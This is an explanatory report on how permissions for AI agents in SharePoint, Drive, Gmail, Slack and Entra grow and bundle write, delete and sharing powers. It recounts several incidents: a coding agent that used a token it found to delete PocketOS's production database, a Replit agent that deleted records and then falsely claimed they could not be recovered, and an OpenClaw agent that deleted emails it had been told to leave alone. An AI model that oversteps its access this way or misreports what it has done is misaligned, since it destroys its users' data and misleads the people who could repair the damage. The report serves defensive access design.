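### SharePoint, all sites or selected ones

In SharePoint, where many companies that use Microsoft's software keep their files, an administrator can grant an app a broad permission such as Files.Read.All, which lets it read the files immediately. Practical 365's *Restrict App Access to SharePoint Online Sites* names three stronger permissions, including Sites.FullControl.All, that give an app access to every site in the company, and points out that many apps need only one site.

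For those apps, Microsoft provides Selected permissions, which grant no access at first. An app gets access only after an administrator consents to the permission, someone assigns the app a role such as read or write on a particular site, and the app presents a token that carries the permission. Microsoft first built this for whole sites and has since extended it to lists, folders and single files.

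The result resembles a dedicated Google user with one shared folder, except that the company doesn't have to create a user. SharePoint records the app's role on the site instead. But assigning an app to a single folder or file stops that item from inheriting permissions from the site, so administrators have another exception to track. Assigning an app to a site also requires a tool that holds Sites.FullControl.All, the permission the company is trying not to grant.

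Both broad and selected permissions can be delegated or application-only. With a delegated token, the app acts for a signed-in user, and SharePoint allows only what both the app and that user may do. An app with an all-sites permission can therefore open only an intern's sites when it acts for that intern. With an application-only token, there is no signed-in user and only the app's own permissions count, so the same permission covers every site. Microsoft calls application-only access higher risk and prefers delegated access where possible.

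### When one connection is "the keys to the kingdom"

A single connection can give an agent access across the whole company. This is true of a service account with domain-wide delegation over Drive and mail, and of an application-only token with full control of every SharePoint site. In both cases, the agent's access isn't limited to what any one person can reach.

An ordinary connection can also give an agent broad access if the account behind it has broad permissions. If an IT administrator connects an agent with her everyday login, approving a plain request to view files may let it see most of the company's data. Priya's login gives access to less. Her 40,000 files include salary data that colleagues shouldn't see, but not the payroll system or the company's source code.

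Stored secrets are harder to spot in advance. People paste passwords and access keys into documents, support tickets and chat messages, where anyone who can read the text can use them. An agent with read-only access to a small folder may therefore be able to get into a database that the connector never covered, and possibly change it. Neither the token's scope nor the folder's sharing settings would show this.

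The phrase is an exaggeration where none of this is true. A Slack bot that is in one channel and has no search access can reveal only that channel. If a dedicated user account has access to just one folder of contracts, a leak may hurt the sales team but doesn't threaten the rest of the company's systems.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

A large theft in August 2025 shows how an outsider can exploit a connected tool's access. Companies connect Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the incident, reports that thieves used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift to enter these companies' Salesforce systems between 8 and at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected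 organizations, though the thieves may have copied data from fewer.

The breach came from stolen tokens, not from a manipulated chat agent or a bad decision by the model. Salesloft published findings from an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which said that the thieves had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, and that they downloaded code and added a guest user there, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports. They then entered the cloud environment where Drift ran and took the tokens that customers had granted to it. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were in that environment. Any integration that stored tokens in the same way would have been exposed, with or without a language model. Google also found no vulnerability in Salesforce itself, whose systems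 accepted the tokens because they were valid.

The thieves used those tokens to count the records in each customer's Salesforce system and then export them in bulk, including support cases. Larsen and colleagues judge that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. After the export, the thieves searched the data for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support cases can contain such secrets because a customer might paste a key while asking for help. Google's account doesn't identify any further system that the thieves entered with what they found.

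Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Until then, the thieves had the standing access that customers had given Drift so that it could work without asking them to sign in again. Salesloft at first indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. But on 28 August Google told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, which they could do only if they knew what they had connected.

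In the same breach, the thieves also stole tokens for Drift Email, which connects to Google Workspace, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in a very small number of accounts. They could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically set up to work with Drift. If Drift Email had used domain-wide delegation to access mail, a thief with its credential could have read any mailbox in the company.

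Some agent vendors now keep credentials away from the model. Claude Tag, for example, stores them separately and attaches them to a request only as it leaves the isolated environment where Claude works. Anthropic says the model never receives them. This is a sensible protection against someone persuading the agent to reveal its credentials, but it would not have stopped the Drift thieves, who took the tokens from the vendor's own systems. A company can't do much about how its vendor stores tokens, but it does decide what each token can access. For Priya's company, that decision determines whether a theft would lose it 300 files or 40,000.

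## Write and delete access, and why one often brings the other

The thieves who used Drift's tokens copied customer records but left the originals in place. An agent that can write to a system can damage the originals too. Suppose Priya's colleagues ask her agent to update the renewals tracker, a spreadsheet in the same folder. The agent only has to change a cell when a customer signs, but it can't do that through a read-only connection, so Priya reconnects Drive with a scope that allows writing. That scope also lets the agent delete files and share them with other people.

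### Five powers called "write"

People use "write" for five powers: creating an item, editing part of it, overwriting its whole content, deleting it, and changing who has access to it. For the tracker, Priya's agent only needs to edit.

Creating something is usually the safest of these actions because it leaves existing items unchanged. Messages are an exception, since a sender generally can't take back a delivered email. Changing access can do serious harm without altering any content. If an agent shares a contract with the wrong address, the file looks the same in its folder, but the recipient may copy it before anyone removes the permission.

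Few systems offer a separate scope for each power. Common scopes combine them as follows:

| Scope | Create | Edit or overwrite | Delete | Change who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive: drive or drive.file | Yes | Yes | Yes, permanently | Yes, including ownership |
| Gmail: gmail.modify | Drafts and sent mail | Drafts and labels | To the trash only | No |
| Gmail: mail.google.com | Drafts and sent mail | Drafts and labels | Yes, permanently | No |
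| Slack: chat:write | Messages | The account's own messages | A bot's own messages, or any that a user could delete | No |
| GitHub: repo | Yes | Yes | Files and branches, but not a whole repository | Yes |

Drive scopes bundle the most permissions. Google describes the broad scope as permission to "see, edit, create, and delete" all of a user's Drive files, but doesn't mention sharing. According to Google's *Method*, a reference page on creating permissions, both the broad scope and the per-file scope let an app share a file or transfer its ownership. The app can turn off the notification email when it shares a file, but not when it transfers ownership.

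A narrower scope covers only Google Docs, and its description also includes deletion. However, Google's reference page for Drive's delete command doesn't list that scope as one the command accepts. A token with only the Docs scope could presumably erase all the text in a document but not delete the file.

Gmail separates write and delete access better. An app with the gmail.modify scope can read, write and send mail, but it can't permanently delete a message without going through the trash. To skip the trash, it needs the full-access scope, which Google tells developers to request only if their app must delete mail immediately and permanently. An app with that scope can permanently delete up to 1,000 messages in one request, according to Muhammad's guide for the email-software company Nylas.

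In Slack, what an agent can delete depends more on its account than on its scope. Slack's *chat:write:bot* lists commands for posting, updating and deleting messages under a single older scope, since replaced by chat:write, according to Slack's *chat:write scope*. A bot that can post can therefore also delete, but a bot token can delete only the bot's own messages. A user token can delete any message its user could, which for an administrator may include colleagues' messages. An older version of Slack's *files:write scope* also combines adding, editing and deleting files.

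GitHub's repo scope lets an app change code and manage collaborators, but deleting a whole repository requires another scope, delete_repo. This separation protects less than it seems to, because unless the repository's rules forbid it, an app with repo alone can still force-push, which replaces a branch's history with a different version.

If the platform gives Priya's agent no delete tool, the agent can't delete anything through the connector. But the token still permits deletion by a thief or by an agent that can send its own commands to the connected system.

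### Whether anyone can undo the change

The harm from a mistaken write also depends on whether someone can reverse it. A trash folder holds deleted items for a while, a version history keeps earlier copies of changed files, and a backup keeps a copy somewhere else. With delayed deletion, the system accepts the request but waits before destroying anything. Without any of these protections, a deletion purges the data immediately.

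People can restore files from Drive's trash folder for 30 days, but Google documents one command that lets software permanently delete a file without moving it to the trash, and another that empties the trash. If an agent permanently deletes a folder, it also deletes everything inside that the user owns. According to Google's help page, people may still be able to recover some files after permanent deletion, but a company can't count on getting back a particular contract it needs.

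Colleagues may also not notice that a file is in the trash. According to the help page, others can still open a shared file that its owner has trashed, until Drive deletes it for good. If Priya's agent trashed a file she owned, a colleague with a link might keep using it for a month and notice only when it was too late to restore it.

A protection is weak if the agent's account can remove it. An agent that can move files to the trash and empty it effectively has permission to delete them permanently. Backups have the same weakness when the same credential can delete both the data and the copies.

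### When an overwrite is worse than a deletion

In Drive, an account can usually overwrite more than it can delete, even though deletion sounds like the most dangerous power and administrators often restrict it first. Only a file's owner can move it to the trash, except in shared drives, which have their own rules. If Priya's company shared the renewals folder with a dedicated account as an editor, that account couldn't delete contracts that other people own, but it could still overwrite them.

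People tend to notice that a deleted file is missing when they look for it. An overwritten file is still in the right folder under the right name, so a colleague may quote a wrong discount from it to a customer. Backups taken after the change will also contain the wrong version.

Version history can restore an overwritten file only while the old version exists. For PDFs, images and other uploaded files, Drive typically keeps earlier versions for 30 days, according to Google's *Manage file revisions*. It may remove them sooner if a file has 100 earlier versions and someone uploads another, so an agent that kept repeating a failed upload could cause Drive to delete the original within hours. Drive never automatically removes the current version. If Priya's agent replaced a signed contract with the wrong PDF in March and nobody opened the file until the renewal in June, Drive would probably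 have kept only the wrong PDF.

Someone can prevent this by marking a version "Keep Forever", which Drive allows for up to 200 versions of a file. But few people would think to do so for each of 300 contracts, and software can delete a marked version anyway. Google Docs and Sheets are safer because apps can't delete their earlier versions, so a bad edit to the tracker is easier to repair than a bad upload over a contract, provided someone notices it. Restoring the old version takes about a minute if someone notices an overwrite the same day, but a purged file may be gone for good.

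### PocketOS and the token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live production database, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two first-hand accounts come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and from Railway, which hosted the database.

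Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, says the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It looked for another credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. It used that token to send Railway one command to delete the storage volume that held the production database, and the data was gone nine seconds later.

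Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and agrees on the main steps. The agent used a long-lived token it had found on the machine, and Railway's API carried out the deletion at once, as it would have for any script with that token. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion for 48 hours so that the user could cancel it, but the agent used an older command without the delay.

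Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service, and he says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. He describes every Railway token as effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or to one project and environment, but this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and led users toward too much access.

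Both may be largely right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited in where they work. He mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps that connect through OAuth, and describes no simple token that could manage domains but not delete storage. A token confined to staging would have saved the production database. But if Crane needed to manage the live service's addresses, he needed a production token, which presumably could also have deleted the production volume.

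The agent's written rules prohibited it from running destructive or irreversible commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked. The rules didn't mention Railway volumes, and Railway's interface checked only the token. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote what he calls a confession, saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

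### What PocketOS got back

Crane wrote his statement the day after the deletion, when he believed the backups had been deleted along with the database. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

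Railway then recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer is running again "with all their data", and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data center fails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April post confirming the recovery. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said it took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. By then, PocketOS's customers had worked through a weekend without their records, so even a full recovery came too late to prevent much of the harm.

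Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it now delays deleting the backups as well. It also promised to make each token's scope clearer. These changes address the main failures in the case, though the delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within two days.

Railway also wants agents to use its MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't "go rogue" because the server has a fixed set of tools is too strong. The PocketOS agent found a stronger token and sent the command itself, bypassing any tool Railway had designed for agents. A safer connector wouldn't prevent that while such a token remained on the machine.

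An agent on a developer's computer can often use any credential stored there. Zitadel's *AI agents don't need to break in. That's the real problem* describes a harmless example in which Claude, while helping to debug something unrelated, began testing whether a Google Cloud tool on the machine could reach any data. Priya's agent runs on OpenAI's platform and has no such access to her laptop.

### The Replit and OpenClaw deletions

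Zitadel, which sells identity software, describes a July 2025 incident involving an agent from Replit, a service for building and running applications. The agent ran commands on a team's live database and erased records for more than a thousand contacts. It had standing access to production, and nothing enforced a separation between production and development. Zitadel doesn't say which account the agent used, but the permission to write to the database also allowed deletion.

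The Replit agent then told the team that nobody could recover the data. This was false, and if the team had believed it and stopped trying, the loss could have become permanent. PocketOS's founder also thought at first that his recent data was gone. After a deletion, checking the system that held the data is a more reliable way to learn what can be restored than asking the agent that deleted it, though the system's own screens may also be misleading.

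In February 2026, a safety researcher asked an agent built with OpenClaw, software that people run on their own computers, to check her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. She told it not to act. During the long session, the software summarized the earlier conversation to save space, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails. It had been able to delete emails all along, and only her instruction had kept it from doing so.

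Zitadel doesn't say which token the OpenClaw agent held or whether the researcher got her mail back. The agent must at least have had permission to move messages to the trash. If the mailbox was in Gmail and the agent used the gmail.modify scope, she would have had 30 days to restore them. With the full-access scope, the agent could have deleted them permanently.

### Which accounts the agents used

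None of these three deletions is known to have involved colleagues sharing an agent-owned account. The PocketOS agent used a credential it found, which Crane had created for another purpose. The Replit agent used access it already had for building the application. The OpenClaw agent worked in the researcher's mailbox, so it presumably acted with her authority through a connection she had set up.

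The cases therefore provide little evidence of how often shared accounts lead to deletions, but they do show why using an end-user account isn't enough to prevent one. The OpenClaw agent was working for the mailbox's owner, who was allowed to delete her own mail. Even if the agent had checked her permissions before every action, it would have found that she could delete all of it.

Zitadel describes the closest case to an agent-owned account, without naming the company. A team building an application gave its agent a service account in the system that managed user logins, with broad permissions to create and manage users. Partway through the session, the agent used the account to delete every user, including the administrator, and nobody could log in to repair the damage. The story deserves some caution, because Zitadel sells products for this kind of problem and gives no verifiable details.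 But the mechanism is plausible, because a service account can do whatever its permissions allow.

Sharing an account also lets more people make mistakes with its write permissions. Only one person was directing the OpenClaw agent, but if Priya's agent could delete files through her account, any of the 12 people in the channel might ask it to "clean up the old contracts", and each might mean something different by "old".

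### Cyera's 188 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data-security company Cyera, tries to count how often agents cause damage without an attacker. The researchers started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and reports by practitioners. They cleaned and grouped the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of them, an AI system directly harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

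Of the 137 cases in which Cyera found what it calls real-world damage, the largest group, with 65 cases, is deletion and code destruction. In almost all of these 65, a coding agent had access to a command line or code repository and could run destructive commands without asking anyone. One user reported that Claude Code had deleted large parts of a Windows drive during a session left unattended for about 40 minutes. At Amazon's cloud business, an internal agent deleted and recreated part of a production environment while troubleshooting, causing an outage of about 13 hours.

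Cyera's exact numbers are less reliable than they look. Its three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218 rather than 188, and the report doesn't say whether a case can count twice. It also gives 65 deletions in the text but 69 in the chart. Some examples have little to do with an agent's permissions, such as a Sears customer-service system whose records were open to the public. A month after Railway and Crane had both announced the recovery, Halamish and Tokarev wrote in another version of the report that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data.

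Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. It attributes the rise to companies letting agents do more without supervision. That may well be part of the reason, but more people were also using coding agents, and more were posting about their failures. Without knowing how many agents were running, nobody can calculate from these cases how likely an agent is to delete something.

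The collection does support the narrower claim that coding agents with destructive permissions have repeatedly deleted things their users wanted to keep. It is a poorer guide to office agents like Priya's. Cyera acknowledges that the collection depends on incidents dramatic enough for someone to report, and it classifies only 23 cases as hidden damage, such as invented records or silently reversed work. A deleted database stops a business within minutes, and the founder may post about it the next day. If an agent replaced a signed contract with the wrong PDF, the company might not find out until the customer disputed the price.

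## How a shared account's reach grows without a new decision

Priya set up her agent's Drive connection, instructions and Slack channel in one afternoon. She may never edit the agent again, but as colleagues keep sharing files with her and people keep joining the channel, the agent can expose more files to more people.

### The argument and its premises

The case for worrying about shared accounts comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

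1. Everyone in the audience can use the account's access through the agent.
2. The account's permissions and the audience are managed in different places, often by different people.
3. Either can grow without any change to the agent.
4. The agent can therefore expose more files to more people without anyone approving the increase.

Everyone who uses Claude in a Slack channel shares its account's access. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, anyone in a channel "gets the same capability", and what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked". A member who can't open a code repository can still ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow Claude to. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary for agents that a whole team directs.

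A builder can narrow the shared access, for example by constraining the agent to one document. But OpenAI warns that its constraints limit what the agent may ask an app to do and don't filter what the app returns. If a builder blocks email searches for the word "confidential", another search can still return an email containing it. Everyone in the audience therefore shares whatever access the platform and the token allow, which may be less than the account has.

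Shared access of this kind seems to be common. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 43% said their organizations ran agents on shared service accounts and 31% said their organizations let agents operate under a person's identity, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). The two groups overlap, and "a person's identity" could mean the identity of the person making the request or of the person who built the agent. Aembit, which sells access software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

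Permissions and audience are also managed separately. OpenAI says that administrators manage group membership separately from an agent's sharing controls. In Priya's company, anyone who owns a file can share it with her in Drive, while channel members add new colleagues in Slack. In a very small company, one person might manage both systems, but she would still make the changes on separate screens. In larger companies, responsibility is split among teams. When the Cloud Security Alliance asked who leads on agents' identity and access, 28% of respondents named security, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT and only 9% the team that manages identities.

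Some products limit how either side can grow without a change to the agent. While an OpenAI agent is live in Slack, only its owner can add or update its apps, so nobody else can give Priya's agent a new connector. Adding a guest to a channel switches Claude off there by default. Microsoft says Copilot Studio administrators can limit how widely builders share an agent, including the number of recipients. None of these limits stops a colleague from sharing another folder with Priya.

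People do approve the individual steps that expand a shared account's reach. One person decides that a new hire belongs in the channel, and another decides that Priya should see a folder. Both decisions may be right, but nobody has decided that the new hire should see the folder.

Permissions and channels can also shrink, so the argument shows only that exposure can grow. In practice, exposure probably grows more than it shrinks, because people complain when they lose access they need but seldom when they have too much. Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First* describes a typical find in old software. A company sets up a service account to connect one other system, and over the years five more integrations come to rely on it. The account's scope grows each time and never shrinks. Convective, a consultancy that sells this kind of clean-up, gives no figures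 for how often it finds such accounts.

### Counting people and files

We can see how fast exposure can grow by counting, for each member of the channel, the files that Priya's account can open and that member can't. The total is the number of person-file pairs that the agent newly exposes.

Suppose each of the 12 members could already open 5,000 of Priya's 40,000 files on their own. The agent then exposes the other 35,000 to each of them, or 420,000 member-file pairs. Over the next year the channel grows to 60 people, each of whom can open the same 5,000 files on their own, and Priya's account gains another 5,000 files that none of them can open on their own.

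| Situation | Members | Newly exposed files per member | Person-file pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Priya connects the agent | 12 | 35,000 | 420,000 |
| If only her files increase | 12 | 40,000 | 480,000 |
| If only the channel grows | 60 | 35,000 | 2,100,000 |
| If both happen | 60 | 40,000 | 2,400,000 |

Exposure rises almost sixfold, although Priya's own access has grown by only an eighth. Most of the increase comes from the channel's growth, which also multiplies the effect of the added files. The extra 5,000 files add 60,000 pairs in a channel of 12 and 300,000 in a channel of 60, though the colleagues who shared them thought they were adding one reader.

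The figure of 2,400,000 is an upper bound on exposure because it assumes that the platform and the token let the agent open every file Priya can, and that nothing restricts the agent to certain documents. It doesn't measure harm. Nobody will ask for 40,000 files, and most of them are probably dull, but the salary spreadsheet could cause more trouble than all the others combined.

The count is more useful for comparing accounts. If every requester signed in personally, the agent would expose no new files to them, however large the channel became, leaving aside answers that other members read. With a service account limited to the 300 renewal files, the count would start at zero if all 12 members could already open them, and rise to 14,400 if none of the 48 newcomers could. That growth would still happen without a new decision about the agent, but it is less than 1% of the total for Priya's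 account.

### Shared folders and groups

Priya's account can gain thousands of files at once when somebody shares a folder with her or a group she belongs to. If the finance team shares its archive with all sales managers, it has no reason to think about a Slack channel that one of those managers connected to an agent months ago.

In Google Drive, people who can open a folder normally inherit access to its contents. According to Google's *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions* (2025), from 22 September 2025 people can no longer restrict access to a single file or folder inside a shared folder. Before then, a colleague could share a folder with Priya but withhold one file in it from her.

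The replacement is a "limited access" folder, which doesn't inherit permissions from the folder around it. The University of Michigan's *Google*, a help page for Drive users, says that permissions on a shared folder now always cascade to everything inside it unless someone sets up one of these, though some older files keep their previous permissions for now. The setting works only on folders, according to Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*, so protecting one sensitive file means putting it in its own folder. In a person's own Drive, the folder's owner can turn the setting on, and so can an editor if the owner lets editors share.

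A file can also gain readers after its owner puts it in a shared folder. Google (2025) says that any later change to the folder's access also applies to the file, even if the owner has stopped editors from sharing the file directly.

Inheritance affects carefully limited accounts too. Suppose Priya's company had given the agent a dedicated account with access to only the renewals folder. If a manager later moves a subfolder of commission statements into it, the agent can read those too. The manager might see "renewals-agent" in the folder's member list and not realize that it answers questions for 60 people. Still, the new rule makes access easier to predict, because the member list is now a better guide to who can open the folder's contents.

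### New members and new editors

Anthropic advises administrators to set Claude's access in each channel to suit the "least-privileged member". If an administrator follows this exactly, Claude exposes only what every member could already open. But if an intern with less access joins the following week, the channel no longer meets the standard. The administrator hasn't changed anything and may not know that anyone has joined.

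New members can also continue sessions that others started. According to Anthropic, each Slack thread with Claude is a single session, and anyone in the channel can continue it by replying. In July 2026, Anthropic offered no way to restrict Claude to named people in a single channel.

OpenAI lets builders share an agent with a whole group. New members get access automatically, without the owner updating the agent. OpenAI presents this as a convenience, and it is one for teams with regular turnover.

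A group can also have permission to edit the agent. When an administrator adds someone to that group, that person can also publish new versions and, unless the agent is live in Slack, configure supported apps. Removing access can take more steps than granting it. If a person has access through two groups and a personal invitation, the highest level applies, and removing one group leaves the access from the other group and the invitation in place.

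### New actions and connectors

An agent can also gain new abilities while its account and audience stay the same. If its token already permits an action, an administrator who enables that action may remove the last barrier to it. Whether existing agents get the action automatically depends on the product.

When an administrator adds a connection for a whole Slack workspace, Claude can also use it in channels created later, unless someone overrides it there. An administrator who connects a data warehouse, a database for company-wide analysis, probably has a few teams in mind, not every future channel. Anthropic's product allows a more careful setup, in which Claude has a read-only key to the warehouse in a general channel and a key that permits changes in the data team's private channel only.

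Microsoft warns about MCP tools in Copilot Studio that are on by default, that builders copy from one agent to another, or that stay active after they are no longer needed. A builder who duplicates a working agent for a new purpose wants its instructions and may not check which tools came with them.

### Access combined across connectors

Connecting a second system can expose more than that system's contents. Anthropic says that in its own use of Claude, each connected system made the others more useful, because Claude could combine a Slack thread, a Drive document, a ticket and a database query in one answer.

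Combining sources can also reveal things that no single source would. Suppose a summary in Priya's renewals folder lists discounts by account number, without customer names, and a meeting title in her calendar includes both the number and the name. A colleague who has seen only the summary doesn't know who got the discount. If Priya connects her calendar, the agent can match the number to the name and tell him. The number of exposed Drive files hasn't changed, so the person-file count doesn't include this kind of growth.

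Anthropic's advice on how much to connect is mixed. Anthropic says the teams who get the most from Claude grant generous access from the start and reduce it later. In the same section, it advises companies to begin with a baseline in a few channels, read the audit trail and extend access "one deliberate grant at a time". The slower approach fits the problem better because a person has to decide on each extension.

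An agent may also use another agent's access. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a study by Arrakis Security, an agent-security company, which found that some agents could pass a task to a second agent with separate credentials. The first agent receives output produced with the second agent's permissions, without being granted those permissions itself. If Priya's agent could consult a finance agent, her colleagues could obtain any information the finance agent would return. Checking Priya's Drive account would not reveal this.

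### Inherited permissions in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft has built inheritance into its system of accounts for agents, Entra Agent ID. Entra is the directory in which many companies keep their staff and software accounts. Microsoft divides an agent's identity into several objects:

- **The blueprint** is a template for one or more agents and holds the credentials they use to sign in.
- **The blueprint principal** represents the blueprint inside a particular company's directory.
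- **The agent identity** is the account that one agent runs under, with its own permissions.
- **The agent's user account** is an optional extra for systems that require a user, such as a mailbox.

The agent identity has no password or key of its own. The blueprint authenticates with its credential and gets a temporary token for that agent identity. The agent identity then exchanges this token for the one it uses on the target system.

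An administrator can grant a permission to a single agent identity or to the blueprint principal. The blueprint's agents inherit a permission granted to the principal only if the blueprint's developer has listed the relevant system as inheritable. The permission then applies to "all present and future agent identities" that the company creates from the blueprint, according to Microsoft.

Suppose a company uses one blueprint for its HR, sales and facilities assistants. The HR assistant needs to read staff profiles, so an administrator grants that permission to the blueprint principal. If the permission is inheritable, the sales and facilities assistants can now read the profiles too, and so can any assistant the company later creates from the blueprint. Granting the permission only to the HR assistant would have avoided this, and Microsoft's guidance recommends that approach when agents need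 different access.

Developers can set inheritance to "all allowed" for a system. Agents then inherit every permission for that system that an administrator has granted to the blueprint principal, though not every permission the system offers. The setting also covers later grants, so an agent's access can grow whenever an administrator approves something new for the blueprint. Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* says that agents inherit permissions "without interactive consent prompts" and advises companies to review inherited permissions regularly.

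That review is awkward because, according to Microsoft, administrators can't see inherited permissions on the agent identity in the Entra admin center or through Microsoft Graph, the interface that other software uses to read the directory. The permissions appear only in the token when the agent runs. But Semperis, an identity-security company, found that the beta version of Graph now lists them on the agent identity, while the standard version, v1.0, doesn't. An audit tool that uses v1.0 could therefore miss the facilities assistant's access to staff profiles. To find it, an administrator has to check the blueprint and its principal as well.

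Microsoft says an Entra administrator must explicitly consent to any permission that lets an agent act without a signed-in user, so someone does approve the added reach. The risk is that the administrator approves a permission for one purpose without realizing how many agents will receive it. Inheritance is optional, and Microsoft says a single agent built in a tool like Copilot Studio typically doesn't need it.

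### What Compass Security could assign to an agent

Microsoft also blocks some permissions for agents, so even an administrator can't grant them. In June 2026, the Swiss security-testing firm Compass Security published a test of this protection. The tester tried to assign an agent identity 1,041 permissions across 79 Microsoft services and other resources. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944, or about 91%.

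The 944 figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts permissions an administrator could grant, not permissions any agent has by default. Many are presumably harmless, and an agent must be able to receive some permissions to be useful.

Compass classifies six of the allowed permissions, all for Microsoft Graph, as dangerous. For example, Entra blocked Application.ReadWrite.All but allowed Application.ReadUpdate.All, which still permits sensitive changes to a company's registered applications. Others among the six concern assigning administrator roles. Microsoft states in its documentation that "tenant-wide write or control isn't allowed for agents" (a tenant is one company's directory). Compass found that this was too strong, at least when it ran the test. Microsoft says its list of permitted roles and permissions will change over time, so it may since have closed some of these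 gaps.

A company therefore can't rely on the block list to catch every excessive grant. If an administrator gives one of the six permissions to an inheritable blueprint, every agent created from that blueprint could receive it.

### Dormant and orphaned agents

An agent's reach can keep growing after people stop using the agent. If everyone in Priya's channel forgot about her agent in the spring, it would still gain access to files colleagues shared with her in the summer.

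Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production environments over 12 weeks. Pogorelec reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. The 180-day figure is better evidence of neglect, because some agents run only quarterly and can go 60 days without running even when they work as planned. Arrakis sells security software for agents, and its customers may not be typical.

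About a quarter of the dormant agents in the study would still start in response to an unsigned request from outside the organization, so people who had never worked there could start them.

Few companies seem to routinely shut agents down. In a separate January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, only 21% had a formal process for doing so, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The title slightly overstates the finding that 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Still, that finding is hard to reconcile with the 68% who reported high confidence that they could see which agents they had. Token Security, another seller of agent-security software, paid for this survey and helped write it.

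Some forgotten agents also have no active owner. Microsoft says these orphaned agents may keep running and accessing data, and often miss the usual reviews because nobody is responsible for them.

If Priya left and IT deactivated her login, her agent's Drive connection would probably fail, much as Slack apps built on user tokens do. Somebody would notice and either repair or delete the agent. An agent on a service account would keep answering. So the type of account that vendors recommend for limiting an agent's reach is also the one most likely to outlast everyone who remembers why it exists. A company that creates a service account therefore also needs to name someone who will eventually shut it down, though this risk isn't a good reason to use a personal login instead.

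### Logs and approvals

An administrator might object that none of this growth is silent, because Slack and Drive keep logs and Entra requires consent. Anthropic records every network call that Claude makes with a company's credentials, and the connected systems also log Claude's actions under its own accounts.

The objection is right that the growth isn't secret. With enough patience, an investigator could probably reconstruct how Priya's agent came to expose 2,400,000 person-file pairs. But a log only helps someone discover a change afterwards, whereas an approval makes somebody consider it beforehand and gives them the chance to refuse. In the cases above, people did approve something, but it was usually not the growth in the agent's exposure:

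| Change | What the person making it approves | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague shares a folder with Priya | Priya can read the folder | Everyone in her channel can ask the agent about it |
| A member adds someone to the channel | That person can read the channel | That person can search Priya's files through the agent |
| An administrator adds someone to a group | That person belongs to the group | That person can use, or even edit, the group's agents |
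| An administrator grants a permission to a blueprint | The blueprint's agents may use it | Future agents inherit it too |

The records of these changes are also scattered. Slack's log can show that someone joined a channel, and Drive's that someone shared a folder, but the agent appears in neither entry. OpenAI keeps a version history for each agent, but it wouldn't help here because Priya never published a new version. OpenAI's analytics page would show more people using the agent, but not how many more files they could reach.

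Copilot Studio warns builders about sharing their credentials and asks them to decide, but the warning comes before publication, when the audience may still be small. Microsoft describes a help desk agent that a support employee connects to an internal database and shares without requiring anyone to sign in. Microsoft says there is no alert or review when someone creates such an agent, and that security teams rarely get an active signal.

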